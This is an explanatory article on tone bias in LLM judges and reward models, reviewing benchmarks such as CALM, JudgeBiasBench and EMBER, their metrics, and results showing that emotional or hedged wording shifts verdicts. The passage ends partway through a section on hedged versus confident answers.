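# Tone bias in LLM judges: how emotion, empathy and hedging change scores independently of correctness

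## What tone bias is and how it is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that compares or scores answers from other models or from people. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no answer key. Tone bias is a systematic change in a judge's verdict caused by emotional, empathetic, apologetic or hedged wording when the quality of the answer stays the same. For example, if a flat answer and a cheerful answer reach the same correct sum and differ only in tone, a judge that regularly prefers one of them shows tone bias. One judge may reward cheerfulness while another punishes it.

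### From verdicts to scores and rewards

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer and returns a number or a verdict such as pass or fail. Much of the vocabulary for judge bias comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. Ye and colleagues mostly used pairwise judging because, they argued, a judge without a reference answer struggles to score objectively and is easily swayed by context. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran nine of the twelve tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). They used only pairwise judging and name pointwise scoring as a gap in their work.

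Lukassen and colleagues also give the judge an instruction, taken from CALM, to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is told to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The instruction does not mention tone, so a judge that reacts to tone in these experiments breaks no explicit rule. The researchers decided that tone should not count, and whether they were right depends on the task.

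To turn verdicts into benchmark scores, the people who run a benchmark have every model answer the same questions, have a judge compare each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and report the share of comparisons each model wins. With pointwise scoring, they average the scores. Averaging over many questions cancels out the judge's random mistakes, but it does not remove tone bias, because a model that habitually apologises does so across many questions.

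Developers also use verdicts as training data. A judge picks one of two answers to a prompt, and the developer stores the winner as "chosen" and the loser as "rejected". The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number per answer instead of text. That number is then used to train another model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. Because a reward model also grades answers, researchers sometimes test it as a judge, alongside language models prompted for a verdict.

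### Bias and judgment error

The clearest definition of judge bias is that of Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, which introduced a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. Let Q stand for task quality, meaning how well an answer does what the instruction asks. Let Z stand for attributes of the answer that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length or formatting in most factual questions. Let C stand for the context of the judgment, for instance a note that most people prefer answer B. The verdict of an ideal judge depends on quality alone:

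verdict = f(Q_A, Q_B)

The verdict of a real judge looks more like this:

verdict = f(Q_A, Q_B, Z_A, Z_B, C)

The judge is biased when a change in Z or C systematically shifts its verdicts while Q_A and Q_B stay fixed. Bias in this sense is a failure of invariance, meaning that the verdict changed when it should not have. Detecting it requires knowing that the two qualities stayed the same, but not which answer is better.

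To count as bias, a change in scores must also be systematic. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, define bias as a systematic, non-random tendency. Many judges change a few verdicts when they receive the identical prompt twice. This variation is a defect, but it isn't bias because it favours no particular wording.

Judgment error is a different failure, in which the judge misreads Q itself because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer which claims that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers this answer does so because it cannot do the arithmetic, not because of the answer's style. They therefore object to CALM's "fallacy oversight", a test of whether judges notice broken reasoning, and would count a failure there as judgment error rather than bias. The objection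 seems right for the study of tone, because otherwise a weak judge would look biased on every test, and a researcher could not tell whether to look for a more capable judge or one less sensitive to wording.

Q depends on the instruction as well as the answer, so the same sentence can belong to Z in one task and to Q in another. Someone who asks for the price of two cars wants a number, and a kind remark adds nothing to it. Someone who writes "my father died last week and I don't know how to get through the funeral" is asking for comfort, and a correct but cold list of arrangements fails the request. A judge that prefers the warm answer there is applying the instruction correctly. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges only on pairs with a reference verdict. They expect that tone may weigh more in the many uses that have no such reference, such as deciding whether an explanation helps a lay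 reader.

Hedging is hard to separate from correctness, even for plain factual questions. If the evidence supports only "probably", then "probably" is part of the right answer, and a judge that penalises it is penalising accuracy. If the fact is settled, the hedge slightly understates its certainty. Because the hedge carries some information about the claim in both cases, a test of hedging never holds Q quite as constant as a test of cheerfulness does.

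### The cues

A cue is a feature of wording that should not change the judge's verdict. The invented examples below all answer the same question: "A red car costs 40% less than a blue car. The blue car costs 100 dollars. How much do both cars cost together?"

| Cue | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Expresses a feeling of the answer's own, such as cheerfulness, sadness, anger or fear | "What a lovely little sum! Both cars together cost 160 dollars!" |
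| Empathetic wording | Acknowledges the user's feelings or offers support | "Percentages can be stressful, and it makes sense that you feel stuck. Both cars cost 160 dollars." |
| Endorsement | Tells users that they were right | "You were right to take off the 40% first. Both cars cost 160 dollars." |
| Apology | Expresses regret to the user | "I'm sorry for any confusion. Both cars cost 160 dollars." |
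| Hedge | Marks a specific claim as uncertain | "It may be that both cars cost 160 dollars." |
| Confident wording | Marks a specific claim as certain | "Undoubtedly, both cars cost 160 dollars." |
| Vagueness | Leaves the specific claim out | "Both cars together cost a bit less than two blue ones." |

Two of these distinctions are easy to miss. Empathetic wording accepts how users feel, while endorsement accepts what they believe, and an answer can do the first without the second ("I can see why that result is upsetting, but the calculation has a mistake in it"). A hedged answer still gives the figure of 160 dollars, but with less certainty, while a vague answer leaves out the figure and so omits part of what the user asked for. A judge that marks down vagueness is therefore usually responding to Q, and an experiment that mixes hedged and vague answers measures two things at once.

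JudgeBiasBench classifies the effect of emotional tone as "sentiment bias" and the preference for confident over hedged wording as "assertiveness bias". Its "sycophancy bias" covers agreement with the user and flattery. In the example for that test, the user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the worse answer states that this is absolutely correct. Because that answer combines endorsement with a false statement, the example is a poor guide to how judges treat harmless encouragement.

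The term "compassion fade", used in CALM and in papers that build on it, is also easy to misunderstand. It means that a judge behaves differently when it sees the names of well-known models instead of anonymous labels. Lukassen and colleagues tested for it by putting the name of an old, weak model such as Mistral-7B on the better answer and that of a strong current one such as Claude Opus 5.5 on the worse answer, to see whether the models' reputations would change the judge's verdicts. Results reported under this term are not evidence about empathetic wording.

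### How a rewriting test works

The standard experiment starts with a pair of answers in which one is known to be better, changes the tone of one answer, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. For its factual questions, CALM used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write both answers to problems in mathematics and science. Both answers reach the official solution at about the same length, but one is clear and coherent and the other is clumsy. In one pair, the clumsy answer to a problem about the price of a pen ends "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". Zhou and colleagues instead drew 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs with human preference labels. For every bias except length, they kept only pairs whose rejected answer was at most twice as long as the chosen one, so that length bias would not be mistaken for another bias.

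Next, a language model rewrites an answer. CALM prompts the model to use a given tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful) while keeping the content, length and conclusion the same. One angry rewrite opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then gives the same arithmetic and the same total. JudgeBiasBench has the model edit both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one.

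To check that the rewrites preserved the content, Zhou and colleagues had a second, stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge each rewritten pair afresh. They kept a pair only if the model's preference matched the original human one. Of the 500 pairs, 397 passed for emotional tone and 351 for confident versus hedged wording. This filter removes rewrites that turned a good answer into a bad one. But the checking model is itself an LLM judge, so if the new tone misleads it, it rejects the pair, and the benchmark loses an item that might have misled other judges too. The remaining pairs therefore probably understate any bias that the checker shares with the judges being tested.

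CALM's emotional rewrites can change an answer's clarity as well as its tone. The two answers in a factual pair are both correct, but they differ in clarity and coherence. An angry or frightened rewrite can easily make the better answer less clear and so reduce its advantage, in which case a judge that changes its verdict may be correct. Lukassen and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, which rest on the same rewrites and on no human checks beyond those that CALM reported. They write that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could show how much of the effect is due to tone. Mechanical insertion can also create a false effect if a faulty template garbles a sentence.

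Finally, the judge evaluates the rewritten pair. A careful design submits every original pair twice and every rewritten pair once, so that the effect of the cue can be compared with how much the judge's verdicts vary when nothing has changed. The order of the answers can also distort results. Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM's released data always lists the better answer first, which makes a judge that tends to choose the first answer look accurate. They shuffled the pairs so that the better answer came first in half of them.

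### Four metrics

The judge's verdict is y on an original pair, y′ when it judges the same pair again, and ŷ after the cue is added. The correct verdict is t, and N is the number of pairs.

Ye and colleagues defined two rates. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same on plain repetition:

RR = (number of pairs with ŷ = y) / N

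CR = (number of pairs with y′ = y) / N

The robustness rate on its own mixes bias with wavering. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract it from the consistency rate and call the result the excess, the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond chance:

E = CR − RR

Correcting for verdicts that change by chance can reverse a comparison between models. The study tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option and write no text. By the uncorrected robustness rate, the median typed decision model looked more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests. By the excess, which corrects for chance, it did so in only three. Typed decision models rarely change a verdict by chance, which made them look more robust under the uncorrected rate.

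Zhou and colleagues use a fourth measure, the bias sensitivity rate. It looks only at verdicts that were correct before the cue and asks how many of them became wrong:

BSR = (number of pairs with y = t and ŷ ≠ t) / (number of pairs with y = t)

An invented example shows how the four measures are related. A judge rules on 200 pairs. When it judges the same pairs again, 196 verdicts stay the same, so the consistency rate is 98%. After an emotional rewrite, 120 stay the same, so the robustness rate is 60% and the excess is 98 − 60 = 38 percentage points. Of the 200 original verdicts, 180 were correct, and 72 of those are wrong after the rewrite, so the bias sensitivity rate is 72/180, or 40%. The other 8 of the 80 changed verdicts went from wrong to right, so the judge's accuracy fell from 90% to 58% (116 of 200).

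The excess is a cautious measure, and a short derivation shows why. Let q be the share of verdicts that the cue really flips and r the share that chance flips, so that r = 1 − CR. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that flips twice is back where it started. A verdict after the cue therefore differs from the original only if exactly one of the two causes acts. If they act independently, this gives

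1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

and, after subtracting r from both sides,

E = q(1 − 2r) = q(2CR − 1)

In the example, 2CR − 1 is 0.96, so an excess of 38 points corresponds to a true effect of about 39.6 points. For a judge that repeats only 90% of its verdicts, a cue that flips 20 in 100 verdicts produces an excess of 16 points. If chance and the cue affect the same close calls more often than they would if they were independent, the excess falls further below q, but never rises above it. This argument assumes that chance flips verdicts on rewritten pairs as often as on untouched ones, which may not hold. A tone could also make the judge's verdicts less repeatable, and some of the additional chance flips would then count as excess.

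For the most consistent judges, even a small excess can be statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues found a statistically significant excess in 81 of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test. They call it a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5 points, as it was in 43 combinations.

The bias sensitivity rate is a more practical measure of how many initially correct verdicts become wrong when a cue is added. It excludes verdicts that were already wrong, so it does not count a judge's existing errors as bias. However, it does not correct for chance. A judge that chose at random would get half the pairs right, then get half of those wrong when the cue was added, and score 50% without any bias.

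Zhou and colleagues guard against this by counting flips in both directions, which can change how a bias sensitivity rate should be interpreted. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, had a rate of 11.4% over the nine biases that apply to it. Of 3,004 verdicts, 288 went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Much of the measured rate may therefore reflect flips caused by the rewriting itself, with only a weak tendency toward wrong verdicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the counts over all twelve biases were 1,087 and 118, a clear shift toward wrong verdicts.

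Accuracy on the original pairs cannot replace any of these measures. Another reward model in the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was almost exactly as accurate as the Skywork model on those pairs (83.1% against 83.0%), but its bias sensitivity rate was about twice as high, at 23.3%.

### Which answer carries the cue

Interpreting any of the four metrics requires knowing which answer the experimenter added the cue to. If a judge rewards the cue, its bias causes errors only when the cue is in the worse answer. When the cue is in the better answer, the bias pushes the judge towards the correct verdict and does no visible harm. The reverse is true for a judge that punishes the cue, whose bias causes errors only when the cue is in the better answer.

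Lukassen and colleagues tested how fake citations affect five LLM judges from 2026. The judges' median accuracy was 67% on the original pairs of answers. It rose to 89% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. The judges penalized the fake citation in both cases, but an experimenter who had tried only the worse answer would have reported that fake citations do not reduce accuracy, or even that they improve it. The effect of emotional tone can also depend on which answer is changed. When Ye and colleagues gave the better answer a fearful tone, GPT-4-Turbo kept 25.4% of its verdicts, compared with 92.1% when they gave the worse answer the same tone.

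Several benchmarks test only whether judges favor a tone, not whether they penalize it. JudgeBiasBench adds emotional tone to the worse answer and removes it from the better one, so a judge can get a low bias sensitivity rate either by ignoring emotion or by strongly penalizing it. Lai and colleagues' automated search for unknown biases has a stricter form of the same limit. A model rewrites only the rejected answer, and the search keeps a candidate bias only if the judge then makes more mistakes. A cue that judges penalize tends to reduce mistakes on these pairs, so the search discards it.

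Pooling the two placements also hides the pattern. If a judge keeps 22% of its verdicts when the cue is on the better answer and 98% when it is on the worse answer, the pooled robustness rate is 60%, which describes neither case. Testing the cue on each answer in turn and reporting the two results separately avoids this problem. The change in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue is also useful to report, because it is positive when the judge rewards the cue and negative when the judge punishes it.

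### A formula with a tone term

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two answers' strengths into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. With one added term it also describes tone bias:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q_A − q_B + g(z_A − z_B))

Here q_A and q_B are the strengths of the two answers on the task, and they play the same role as Q above. z_A and z_B are the amounts of the cue in each answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The judge's weight g is positive if the judge rewards the cue, negative if it penalizes the cue, and zero if the cue has no effect. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half.

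Suppose A is the better answer by one unit, so that q_A − q_B = 1, and the judge's weight is either +2 or −2. The judge then picks the better answer with these probabilities:

| | No cue | Cue on the better answer | Cue on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rewards the cue (g = +2) | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| Judge punishes the cue (g = −2) | 73% | 27% | 95% |

The two rows mirror each other, and a test that fills only the last column makes the second judge look excellent. If both answers carry the cue to the same degree, z_A − z_B is zero and the tone term drops out, so the probability returns to 73% for either judge. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so it adds g times z to the score with no second answer to cancel it.

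The formula also explains why a cue of fixed strength does the most harm when the two answers are close in quality. With a quality gap of 4 units instead of 1, the judge that penalizes the cue still picks the better answer 88% of the time when that answer carries the cue. The data fit this account for most cues. In the tests on typed decision models, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Lukassen and colleagues treated two tests as exceptions, emotional tone and citations on the better answer, because those flipped even confident verdicts.

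A cue can shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. Under four of the cues, including emotional tone, the median typed decision model had 19 to 24% of prompts where its probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. These shifts don't affect a count of winners, but training that uses the probability as a reward passes them on to the policy.

The formula cannot separate the effect of tone from a change in quality using one judge's verdicts alone, however many are collected. A rewrite that makes answer A sound frightened may also make it harder to follow, so that q_A falls as z_A rises. A drop of 2 units in quality would then produce the same verdicts as a weight of −2 on tone. Separating the two requires evidence from outside the judge, such as human verdicts on the same rewritten pairs or rewrites shown to leave clarity unchanged.

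## Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites of answers

CALM, released in October 2024, includes a test of emotional tone on school mathematics and science questions. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges on the same rewrites two years later. In both tests, most judges tended to be less likely to choose an answer once it sounded emotional. A third test, in JudgeBiasBench, gives much lower figures for most prompted judges, but it adds emotion to the worse answer, so a dislike of emotion does not show.

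### The 2024 test

The questions come from three public datasets: GSM8K (math word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (harder competition problems) and ScienceQA (multiple-choice school science questions). Six language models judged CALM's answer pairs. Each pair had a clear answer and a clumsy one, and one of the two was written in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

Of the six judges, ChatGPT was the most robust, keeping 80.4% of its verdicts after the emotional rewrites, and Qwen2 was the least, keeping 65.1%. Chance explains little of this loss, because all six judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts when Ye and colleagues sent them the unaltered pairs twice. Even ChatGPT's consistency fell by more than 16 points when emotion was added. The judges tended to prefer the answer without emotion. Cheerfulness had the smallest effect and fear the largest.

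The number of questions behind these rates is unclear. CALM's overview lists 500 items for the emotion test, but the released file contains emotional rewrites for only 150, 50 from each collection. Lukassen and colleagues used those 150. Each question had versions with either answer rewritten in one of four tones, and with a few versions missing, this gave them 1,193 prompts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CALM calls ChatGPT, they found a robustness rate of 81%, almost exactly the same as the 2024 figure.

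### The same rewrites before newer judges

Eight of the fifteen judges in the 2026 replication were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. They appeal to people who need many verdicts, because a verdict from a 2026 LLM judge costs about 37 times as much at the median. The other seven were LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026.

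The table shows how often each judge chose the clear answer over the clumsy one (its accuracy) and its excess over both placements in percentage points, with the 95% interval.

| Judge | No tone | Tone on better answer | Tone on worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typed decision models** | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 37 (34–39) |
| Kev 4B | 99% | 22% | 100% | 39 (37–41) |
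| Tev1 4B | 99% | 47% | 100% | 25 (22–28) |
| Solar Decide | 96% | 49% | 98% | 24 (21–27) |
| D1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 35 (32–37) |
| Perplexity Decider | 100% | 41% | 100% | 29 (26–32) |
| Clef | 100% | 42% | 100% | 29 (26–32) |
| Clef Flash | 91% | 46% | 97% | 27 (25–29) |
| **LLM judges, 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% | 17 (14–21) |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% | 30 (27–33) |
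| **LLM judges, 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% | 38 (35–41) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% | 29 (26–31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% | 31 (28–33) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% | 35 (32–38) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% | 35 (32–37) |

When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 LLM judge's fell from 97% to 30%. Accuracy below 50% means the judge usually chose the clumsy answer. GPT-6.1 Sol chose it in more than four pairs out of five, even though it reasons before replying (at a low effort setting) and, like the other LLM judges, writes a short explanation before its verdict.

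Over these two years, LLM judges have become less sensitive to the order of the two answers, but not to emotional tone. Swapping the order produced an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any LLM judge of 2026. For emotional tone, the excess was 17 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30 for GPT-4o, and it is between 29 and 38 for the newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low figure for tone is hardly a merit. When GPT-4-Turbo replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the flaw in about a third of cases, and a judge that is so insensitive to how an answer is written will probably also react less to its tone.

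An emotional tone on the worse answer hardly changed accuracy, but the judges may still have penalised it. Most of them already chose the better answer in at least 97% of pairs, so there were almost no mistakes for such a penalty to correct. If all pairs had the same gap in strength, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a gap of 3.5 units at 97% accuracy and −0.8 at 30%, a shift of 4.3 units. The same shift against the worse answer would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.96%, too small a change to see in 150 pairs. Two of the judges that started with lower accuracy did improve, Clef Flash from 91% to 97% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 94% to 98%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 87% to 82%, so it may have slightly favoured the worse answer when that answer sounded emotional.

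When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, about half of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability above 0.9 flipped. However, turning a language model into a typed decision model does not seem to add to the problem. Perplexity and Cloudflare built Perplexity Decider and Clef on Qwen3.8-27B, and both have an excess of 29 points under emotional tone, compared with 35 for Qwen. But when the judge is told that most people prefer the other answer, the excess is 6 points for Qwen and 26 and 27 for the two models built on it.

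### The four tones compared

Some tones do much more harm than others. For each tone, the next table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the better answer had that tone. Each figure is the median across judges, with the lowest and highest judge in brackets.

| Tone on the better answer | Typed decision models | LLM judges, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 67% (49–81%) | 56% (45–70%) |
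| Sad | 31% (4–49%) | 25% (21–47%) |
| Angry | 38% (21–66%) | 20% (9–23%) |
| Fearful | 27% (7–36%) | 24% (17–41%) |

The median on the worse answer was 98% or 99% for every tone and both kinds of judge. Cheerfulness again did the least harm. Fear did the most harm to the typed decision models, as in CALM, but anger did the most harm to the 2026 LLM judges.

It is debatable whether all of this is bias. The judge is instructed to pick the more helpful answer, and an angry rewrite that asks whether it has to spell things out insults the person who asked. Many human graders would mark it down too. A fearful rewrite can sound unsure of its result, so the test can measure hedging as well as emotion. Cheerful rewrites have neither problem, which makes them the fairest of the four tests, and they still made the median 2026 LLM judge change 44% of its verdicts. They also lowered the probability that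 the typed decision models assigned to the better answer by 0.29 at the median, compared with 0.58 for fearful rewrites.

### When the worse answer is the emotional one

JudgeBiasBench, from March 2026, uses a wider range of requests. Zhou and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash tone down the emotion in the answer that human annotators had preferred and add emotion to the one they had rejected. In the benchmark's example, the rejected answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The table shows the bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after this change. The fine-tuned judges are models trained specifically to grade answers.

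| Judge | Accuracy before | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted language models** | | |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 83.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 81.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.7% | 22.3% |
| **Fine-tuned judges** | | |
| Selene-1-Mini | 74.6% | 20.6% |
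| JudgeLM-7B | 49.6% | 23.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | 66.2% | 32.7% |
| Prometheus-7B | 65.2% | 51.4% |

The low rates at the top do not prove that those judges ignore emotion, because judges that penalize emotion also get low rates when only the worse answer is emotional. In the replication, the median 2026 LLM judge changed most of its verdicts when the better answer was emotional, but it would get a rate of 1 or 2% on a benchmark that added emotion only to the worse answer.

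Kimi-K2 was right on about 332 of the 397 unmodified pairs and wrong on about 65. Making the worse answer emotional should correct many of those 65 verdicts if Kimi-K2 penalizes emotion, but few if emotion has no effect. Zhou and colleagues report the number of corrected verdicts only for all twelve biases together, so it remains unclear which is the case.

A penalty for emotion cannot explain the high rates further down. A judge that changes a fifth or more of its correct verdicts to favour a worse answer rewritten in an emotional tone either prefers emotional answers or changes its verdicts easily after any rewrite. Prometheus-7B's 51.4% is about the rate that random guessing after the rewrite would produce. Guessing alone is unlikely, because over all twelve biases 1,251 of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, while random guessing would have given about 1,490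 and 760. But those counts do not show how much of its rate under emotional tone comes from a preference for emotion.

The four fine-tuned judges have higher rates than every prompted model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Model size does not explain the gap, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about as large as most of the fine-tuned judges but have roughly half the rate of the best fine-tuned judge. Zhou and colleagues suspect that current fine-tuning teaches judges to rely on surface features. The gap could also come from differences in the underlying models, some of which are older.

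The benchmark's filter may also have lowered the rates if an emotional tone misled Gemini-2.5-Pro, the model that checked the rewrites. The size of this effect is hard to judge, but the filter removed fewer pairs from the emotion test than from any other test it was applied to, which suggests that an emotional tone seldom misled Gemini.

### Tone or loss of clarity

The objection that emotional rewrites also reduce clarity is serious for CALM, because GPT-4-Turbo's instructions required the worse answer to be worse only in clarity, coherence and user satisfaction. A rewrite that spoils the better answer's writing therefore removes its whole advantage. One angry rewrite includes the line "Add 'em up, and what do you get?", which resembles the chatty style of the worse answers.

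For comparison, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad the better answers with redundant sentences, which makes them more tiresome to read. Padding lowered the median 2026 LLM judge's accuracy by 12 points, from 97% to 85%, while an emotional tone lowered it by 67. When GPT-4-Turbo turned the reasoning into nonsense and left only the result intact, the same judges changed 93% of their verdicts. The effect of an emotional tone is thus much closer to that of nonsense than to that of padding. The padding and nonsense tests used 500 pairs instead of 150, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Rewriting alone does not explain the effect of emotion. If lost clarity is the cause, the emotional versions must be far less clear than the padded ones.

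In one version of the experiment, each typed decision model answered a separate question for each of the six criteria in the instruction. Over both placements, an emotional tone lowered the answer's probability of winning by 0.26 on both helpfulness and relevance, 0.25 on accuracy, 0.23 on depth, 0.22 on level of detail and 0.14 on creativity. CALM's prompt told the rewriting model to leave the content and conclusion alone, so an emotional answer should be about as accurate as before. The models seem to make one overall judgment of the answer and apply it to nearly every criterion. Either emotion or poor clarity could cause that judgment, and the breakdown does not show which.

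Some emotional rewrites flipped almost every LLM judge's verdict, and others flipped almost none. After allowing for how readily each judge flips, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that either these items are hard for any model or the rewrites change more than the tone. They say that only human judgments of the same items, which they did not collect, could decide between the two explanations.

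The 90% is weaker evidence of damaged clarity than it appears. The statistical model has no separate term for placement, so it counts placement as part of the prompt. In about half of the prompts the tone is on the worse answer, where hardly any judge flips, and this alone produces much of the agreement between judges. If two judges flipped independently, each at the median rate for the given tone and placement, the second would flip in about 70% of cases when the first did and in about 16% when the first did not. The actual figures for pairs of 2026 LLM judges are 81% and 10%, so some rewrites do seem to be more damaging than others in the same tone.

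A more direct experiment would give both answers in a pair the same tone. It would need no new rewrites, because CALM has both answers in each tone. If the judges only dislike the tone, the dislike should cancel out and their accuracy should return to about 97%. If the rewrites damage clarity, accuracy should stay low, because the better answer loses its advantage while the clumsy one has little clarity to lose. This reasoning depends on a tone counting equally against a clear and a clumsy answer, which may be only roughly true. The 600 prompts (150 pairs in four tones) would cost less than five dollars at the replication's prices, even with the most expensive LLM judge. CALM's test and the replication both put the tone on one answer at a time, so neither included this comparison.

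Another approach would leave the worked solution unchanged and add one emotional sentence before it, such as "What a lovely little sum!", with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control. People unaware of the study's purpose could rate the clarity of each version and say which answer they prefer. If they found the versions equally clear and the LLM judges still switched away from the cheerful one, tone would be the cause.

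JudgeBiasBench suggests that a language model can add emotion to an answer without obviously damaging it. Two doctoral students checked twelve of its emotional pairs and found that in all of them the emotion was present, the text was still fluent and faithful to the original, and the better answer was still better on substance. With so few pairs, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The rewrites are also of the worse answers, where a penalty for emotion does not show. Editing the better answers with the same care would make a much stronger test than CALM's.

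### Why a judge might dislike emotion

Ye and colleagues suggest that the judges may reproduce the affect heuristic, the human habit of judging things by the feelings they evoke. The results only partly support this hypothesis. Sad, angry and fearful tones did more harm than cheerful ones, as it predicts. But in its simplest form, it also predicts that cheerfulness should help an answer, and the cheerful rewrites made the better answers lose.

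A simpler explanation fits at least as well. Textbooks and worked solutions use a neutral style, and a model that has learned this style from its training text may mark down any departure from it, with anger and fear counting as larger departures than cheerfulness. The two explanations predict different scores on other kinds of requests. If the judges are applying a convention for mathematics and science, their penalty for emotion should shrink where people expect some warmth, such as in a letter of condolence. CALM's emotional rewrites cannot test this because they cover only questions with a definite answer.

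## Hedged against confident answers

Most controlled tests on factual questions have found that judges prefer the answer without the hedge. This may be because worked solutions in textbooks seldom contain hedges, so a judge that has learned their style might mark down "it may be that" along with cheerfulness. Still, one would expect judges to reward caution, because developers increasingly train language models to express how sure they are, as part of making them honest, and use many of the same models as judges.

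### Markers of certainty and doubt in EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, October 2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took the 20 markers of certainty and the 20 hedges that language models produce most often. The most common were "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". They had GPT-4o insert one of these phrases into an existing answer without changing its meaning, then checked the edited answers by hand and corrected a few per cent of them.

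The pointwise half of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. GPT-4 wrote half, and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot of 2023, wrote the rest. People had already labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one version of the candidate answer (plain, marked as certain, or hedged), and replies only "Yes" or "No". The flip rate is one minus the robustness rate, so it includes any flips that happen by chance.

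The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's 844 correct answers. The last column gives the flip rate for New Bing's 847 correct answers.

| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, marked certain | Accepted, hedged | Flip rate, marked certain | Flip rate, hedged | Flip rate, hedged (New Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 5.1% | 47.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
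| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 9.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 Turbo differ from those in the paper's summary table, where that judge's results for correct and incorrect answers seem to be swapped. The separate results for the two question collections combine to 91.7% on plain correct answers, which the summary lists under incorrect ones. With the columns corrected, GPT-4 Turbo marks correct hedged answers down slightly, like the other four judges, whereas Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that favours answers with markers.

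Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less affected by the markers. The two Llama models fit this, but GPT-4o flipped more than twice as many verdicts on GPT-4's hedged answers as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Almost all of those flips went from right to wrong. GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6%, up from 82.1%), so hedging made it less likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

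Part of the penalty may come from EMBER's choice of hedges. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" make up 15% of them, and a judge could reasonably read either as a refusal to answer. Another 7% are "seems unlikely", which can reverse the meaning of a claim.

The pairwise half has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Either answer can be plain, hedged or marked as certain. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The table gives the accuracy in five of the nine combinations, and the flip rate when only the correct answer is hedged.

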